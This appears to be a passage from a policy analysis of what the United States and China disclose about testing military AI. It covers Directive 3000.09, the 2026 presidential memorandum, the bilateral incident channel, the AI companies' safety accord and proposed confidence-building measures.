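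A country that shares safety technology can be just as uncertain about the recipient. American laboratories continued to help China's civilian nuclear institutes after 1999, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive materials. Hecker believes this work improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, but he also says he isn't sure how much of it the military sites adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with them. Similarly, an army that gave a rival its test protocol would know that the rival had it, but not whether the rival had used it on the swarm at the border.

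AI makes this problem worse, since a PAL can stay in a warhead for years but a test result may be out of date after the system's next update. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists other differences that scholars often raise, such as that private firms do much of the work on AI and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. She argues that the comparison can still help identify nuclear policies that would not work for AI.

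The motive to help is weaker too. An accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States gained directly from locks on Soviet weapons. If B's swarm turns back in fog, A loses nothing and may even welcome it. A gains only from tests that catch failures that could hurt its own people or start a war by mistake, such as a swarm crossing the border or attacking the wrong troops. An offer to help with only those failures would be easier to defend at home.

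Working together on safety can reveal how a rival behaves, even if handing over a device can't. From their conversations with Chinese scientists, Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China relied more on careful handling than on design to keep its warheads safe. The warheads were apparently not built to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point. China would hardly have admitted this in a published safety policy. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit, but some contact between experts continues. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held talks on the subject at a training centre outside Beijing that the United States and China had opened together ten years earlier.

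## What states disclose about military AI testing in 2026

Scientists who meet counterparts from a rival country can learn things neither government publishes, but most foreign analysts have to rely on public documents. The United States publishes a good deal about how its forces are supposed to test military AI and much less about what the tests find. China's statements in talks with the United States have mainly concerned risk and human control.

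### What the American rules reveal

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive permits these weapons under conditions that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. Testers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or request an operator's input. The directive also requires new checks after a weapon changes.

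Weapons covered by the directive's senior review also need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the three officials are the same at both stages. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

A rival can learn from the directive that an American attack swarm should have faced realistic countermeasures before soldiers received it, but not whether the Pentagon put a particular swarm through the senior review, waived it, or decided the swarm didn't need one. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Little had changed nearly three years later, when DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the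 department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that it may have to if its competitors do. Without confirmation, rivals can't know whether the United States is exercising the conditional restraint this seems to imply, so they can't respond to it.

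Congress is entitled to know more. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. It must also report to them every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A more recent law requires it to notify Congress of every waiver. These disclosures go to Congress, so foreign defence ministries won't necessarily see them.

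A yearly count of waivers would be fairly safe to publish. A rival would learn whether the Pentagon was using the exception once a year or for half of its new weapons, but nothing about how those weapons perform. But a sudden rise might suggest that the Pentagon was preparing for a fight.

The directive has no specific test protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. It states what tests have to establish but leaves the methods to other documents, such as the Pentagon's 2024 test manual and 2025 guidebook. It also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or cyber weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Unless it does, a rival can't assume that the Pentagon reviews targeting software as strictly as the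 drones that act on its output.

The table sorts the main kinds of American disclosure by what a rival can learn from them.

| What is public | Capability | Assurance practices | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing | What tests must establish and who approves a weapon | None |
| The 2024 test manual | Nothing | How testers should work, with some kinds of AI left for later | None |
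| The 2025 guidebook | Very little | Recommended methods | A few examples, such as the hazard analysis that found 50 more issues |
| Demonstrations and drone contests | Some | Very little | Rankings, or success on the day |
| Accounts by officials and developers | Some | Some | Occasional failures, such as those of the dogfighting program |

The official documents are almost entirely about practices. Results come out piecemeal, usually because somebody involved chose to talk about them.

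### A rewrite in ninety days

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has two aims that can conflict. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test the AI they adopt rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable.

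The memorandum doesn't identify the unnecessary barriers, so a foreign analyst can't tell whether it means duplicate paperwork or the months that testers spend flying a swarm in fog. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats both aims and adds that in May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A rival can learn something about speed from that agreement, but nothing about testing.

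A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect people if the new version shortened testing. He feared friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would restrict or expel American forces. Even a senator had to ask whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, so a rival can't expect to know much.

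His letter is evidence only that an American senator thought testing was at risk, but a Chinese planner inclined to assume the worst could easily take it as proof that the Pentagon had cut testing.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) still treated the revision as pending in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon had publicised the previous version in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, but no similar announcement seems to have followed the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new version quietly.

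The memorandum also required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. Officials would then review the methods before publication, "where appropriate". This qualification makes a failure to publish hard to interpret. Suppose a foreign analyst initially thinks the methods are equally likely to be rigorous or weak. Under a firm promise to publish, the Pentagon might publish rigorous methods 95% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time, so the analyst could be 91% confident that unpublished methods were weak. If the Pentagon is free to withhold either kind, those rates might be 60% and 40%, and the analyst could be only 60% confident.

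The escape clause protects the Pentagon from suspicion whether it is careful and has good reasons for secrecy or is careless.

The memorandum directs American intelligence agencies to study foreign AI governance, giving priority to foreign technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. The agencies would therefore probably read a Chinese test standard closely. They might not read it with an open mind, because the memorandum also states, without giving evidence, that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

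The White House has also been secretive about civilian testing. In August 2026 it went through a framework for evaluating advanced AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that this could give some companies a head start. The framework is for commercial models rather than weapons, but the dispute shows that knowing a test standard can help competitors prepare for it, even if they see no results.

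### What China has said

China set out its position on military AI in a 2021 official paper, which warned that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", undermine trust between states and escalate conflicts (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Lonergan also notes that AI is central to Beijing's newest five-year plan, whose stated aim is to take the "commanding heights" in science and technology. Beijing and Washington send each other much the same message, that AI is dangerous and that they intend to lead in it.

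At a United Nations conference in March 2025, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also called for trust-building and for countries to work together on AI governance. At the same time, he complained that the United States was pressing its allies not to sell advanced chips to China, according to Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

These are statements of principle and intention. An American analyst couldn't learn from them how the Chinese military decides that a drone swarm is ready, how it tests one in bad weather, or who can stop a release. They also don't show that Chinese testing is poor. Part of the American record exists because Congress demands explanations and reporters ask questions, and that pressure has little to do with the quality of testing.

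Chinese experts have said more about testing than their government has in these statements. They helped write the 22 model practices that CNAS summarised in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion. The discussions were a *track 2* dialogue, so the participants were academics and former officials who couldn't commit their governments. Their agreement shows that Chinese and American specialists can describe good testing in the same words, but it doesn't show whether either military tests that way.

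### Declarations, summits and the weapons talks

In November 2023 the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The separate REAIM summits on responsible military AI took place in the Netherlands in 2023, South Korea in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña principles, which include one on sharing information about national oversight.

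The United States wrote the first of these texts but did not sign the latest. Declining to sign a declaration is weak evidence about testing, as signing one is, because both are easy to do. A rival might still take the US absence as a sign that Washington has lost interest in such commitments.

The United Nations is addressing military AI through a General Assembly resolution and a set of talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres called the resolution, 79/239, an important first step towards getting states to assess the risks and opportunities of military AI. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and became a formal group of government experts in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban these weapons, but the United States does not currently support a ban. The talks work by consensus, so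 any state can block a rule, including one on disclosure.

Most public information about AI that armies have already used in war comes from journalists. Marijan makes this point about *decision-support systems*, which advise a human instead of firing a weapon themselves and have helped to choose targets in Gaza and Ukraine. States have disclosed little about which systems they use or how. She wants them to exchange information about operators' training, the time operators get for each decision, and the limits on what the software may do alone. Most of this concerns how an army uses a system, but it would also help a rival judge the testing, because a test in which operators had five minutes for each target reveals little about a war in which they have seconds.

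### From the White House to Shenzhen

The United States and China, the two countries with the most to learn about each other's testing, have started talking about AI directly. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" (quoted by Lonergan).

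The two governments described the summit differently. The United States announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI, since Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of "AI". China was less specific about arrangements. It said that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

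Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

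Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, pointed out that the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. They wouldn't slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them. She therefore judged them as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary and usually non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. That standard seems fair, but even by it, neither side would learn much about the other's tests from the two main results, a statement on human control and a channel for incidents.

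#### Human control

Human approval of a strike doesn't show that the system recommending it was tested. Marijan cites press reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza, which suggest that some operators spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was male. Israel hasn't released enough information to show how typical this was. If the reports are right, humans took part in those decisions, but that doesn't show anyone had measured how often the software chose the wrong person.

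Governments can also mean different things by "human control". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an official white paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. It requires only that people decide, with proper care, how, when, where and why to use it. A Chinese official who said "human control" might have meant something stricter or looser, and nothing made public about the Shenzhen talks shows what was meant.

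*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), written by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, takes the more useful approach of treating human control as something to test. It recommends that militaries find out how far operators can supervise a system under operational conditions. If China and the United States each confirmed that they ran such tests, the statement on human control would at least be about conduct that somebody could check.

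#### The incident channel

A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a disaster even if states shared nothing about testing through it. If one of State B's drones strays over the border because its software has misread a landmark, State A may think an attack has begun. A quick message from B could stop A from retaliating, if A believes it.

Silence on the channel would be hard to interpret. Suppose a military that tests well has a 5% chance each year of an incident serious enough to report, and one that tests badly has a 25% chance. An observer starts at even odds that a military tests well, then hears nothing for a year. If militaries report every incident, the observer should now be 56% confident that this one tests well. If they report only half of them, the figure is 53%. If those that test well report everything and those that test badly report nothing, it is 49%, so a quiet year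 counts very slightly against the military.

A notice would be just as ambiguous. With full reporting, a notice during the year would cut the observer's confidence that the military tests well from 50% to 17%. But if only careful militaries report, the same notice would prove that this one is careful. The observer would have to know how honest the rival is before learning anything about how well it tests. An honest report can also make a government look careless, which gives it a reason not to send one.

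### An accord whose audits can stay private

Days after Xi's visit, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of safety controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

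- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Information about a model's safety therefore goes no further than the company's board. The accord is voluntary, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it doesn't require companies to publish audit results and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms the same way.

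The accord covers commercial models, but it matters a little for military ones because the Pentagon is putting commercial AI on its classified networks. Even a published audit would leave most of a rival's questions unanswered, because a model that a company shows to be reliable by itself may not be reliable when an army connects it to thermal cameras and a swarm of drones. Under the experts' model practices, militaries would test the whole system, including how new parts work with older ones. A company's auditor would normally see only one of those parts.

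Gan, an economist, also doubts that private audits would slow a race. In his model, three AI laboratories divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. With 5% going to safety, racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure he takes from an illustrative scenario. Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the risk to 53.6%, but the laboratories offset part of this benefit by raising the research share from 50% to 75%. If a common rule also limited the research share, the risk would be 4.1%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, and its numbers are too speculative to apply to weapons. But as in the race between states, an audit that stays inside one company gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

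In the same model, if every laboratory published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Publishing findings gives rivals the know-how itself, which announcing how far a swarm can fly does not. Armies in a real rivalry won't share that know-how. Gan also points out that actual releases are late and incomplete, so they fall short of the openness the model assumes.

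### What the current proposals would reveal

Think tanks have proposed several ways for rivals to become less opaque about military AI. Only some of them would make testing more visible.

| Proposal | What states would share | What a rival would learn about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Model practices, summarised by CNAS (December 2024) | Test processes, standards for rigour, how they rate accidents | A good deal about practices, nothing about results |
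| Marijan for CIGI (December 2025) | Doctrine, types of systems, safety measures, incidents and near misses, notice of major tests | Some practices and some failures, along with capability |
| Brookings (September 2026) | Views on acceptable uses of AI in national security | Little, since the subject is use |
| The dialogue and incident channel that Lonergan assesses (November 2026) | Views on risk, and notice of incidents | That something went wrong, but not necessarily why |

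The model practices ask for the most disclosure on testing. They call on states to publish parts of their test processes and, where national security allows, to consider releasing the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test safety-critical components and how to rate the severity of possible accidents. The list also includes documentation standards, legal review procedures and doctrine for designing systems. It leaves out test results and performance figures, so these disclosures are fairly safe.

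Several of the other practices would be worth publishing as rules, because a military either follows them or doesn't. One is to retest a system before every deployment to a different environment. Another is to state in the test plan when simulation will replace real trials and how testers will check the simulation's accuracy. This second rule would be especially informative about drone swarms, since satellites can't photograph simulated flights. The text also raises for governments the questions of which practices could become binding and how to enforce them, but it leaves both open.

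Marijan proposes that states report regularly on their doctrine, the kinds of AI they are developing and their safety measures. An international registry, perhaps under the United Nations, could collect yearly reports that include near misses. Near misses are more common than accidents, so a pattern would appear sooner, but they are also easier to leave out because outsiders rarely see them. Marijan suggests that a neutral host such as the International Committee of the Red Cross could assess the reports, which would make them somewhat more credible.

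The proposed voluntary registry is meant to reassure other states that a participant has no secret destabilising programmes. It can't do so reliably, because a state with a secret programme would leave it out, just as the Soviet Union denied having biological weapons. States would also report which systems they are developing, which could tempt evenly matched rivals to speed up their own work. They could avoid this by reporting only their safety measures.

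Notice of major tests, another of Marijan's suggestions, falls somewhere in between. Each notice would show that a test was taking place, and a series of them over several years would make it harder for a state to pretend that a swarm had been tested when it hadn't. But notices would also reveal when tests happen, which a summary published after the swarm enters service would not.

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreement on uses would be valuable, but it would not settle how to handle testing. For example, two governments could agree that no swarm may attack within ten kilometres of their border, but neither would know whether the other's swarm can reliably locate the border.

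Supporters of smaller steps can fairly reply that an incident channel was never meant to prove that anybody tests well. A United Nations study that Marijan cites recommends starting with politically easy measures and building on them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Cold War, when they exchanged data, announced military exercises in advance and let observers attend. But those measures dealt with things observers could see, such as tanks returning to barracks after an exercise instead of starting an invasion. Observers can't tell how a drone swarm's software performed in last month's trials by watching the swarm land.

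The US–China channel could still provide some information about testing if the two governments decided what an incident report must contain. They will need to define an incident anyway, and *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* lists what such a standard might settle: which incidents call for an investigation, whether anyone outside the country takes part, and how much the state should disclose. It would also help if each report stated whether the system's software had changed since its last full test. This would reveal nothing about range, sensors or failure rates, but either side would find it hard to explain a run of reports about untested updates. A government could lie, but if its drone crashed across the border, the other side would have the wreck and might be able to check which version of the software was on board.
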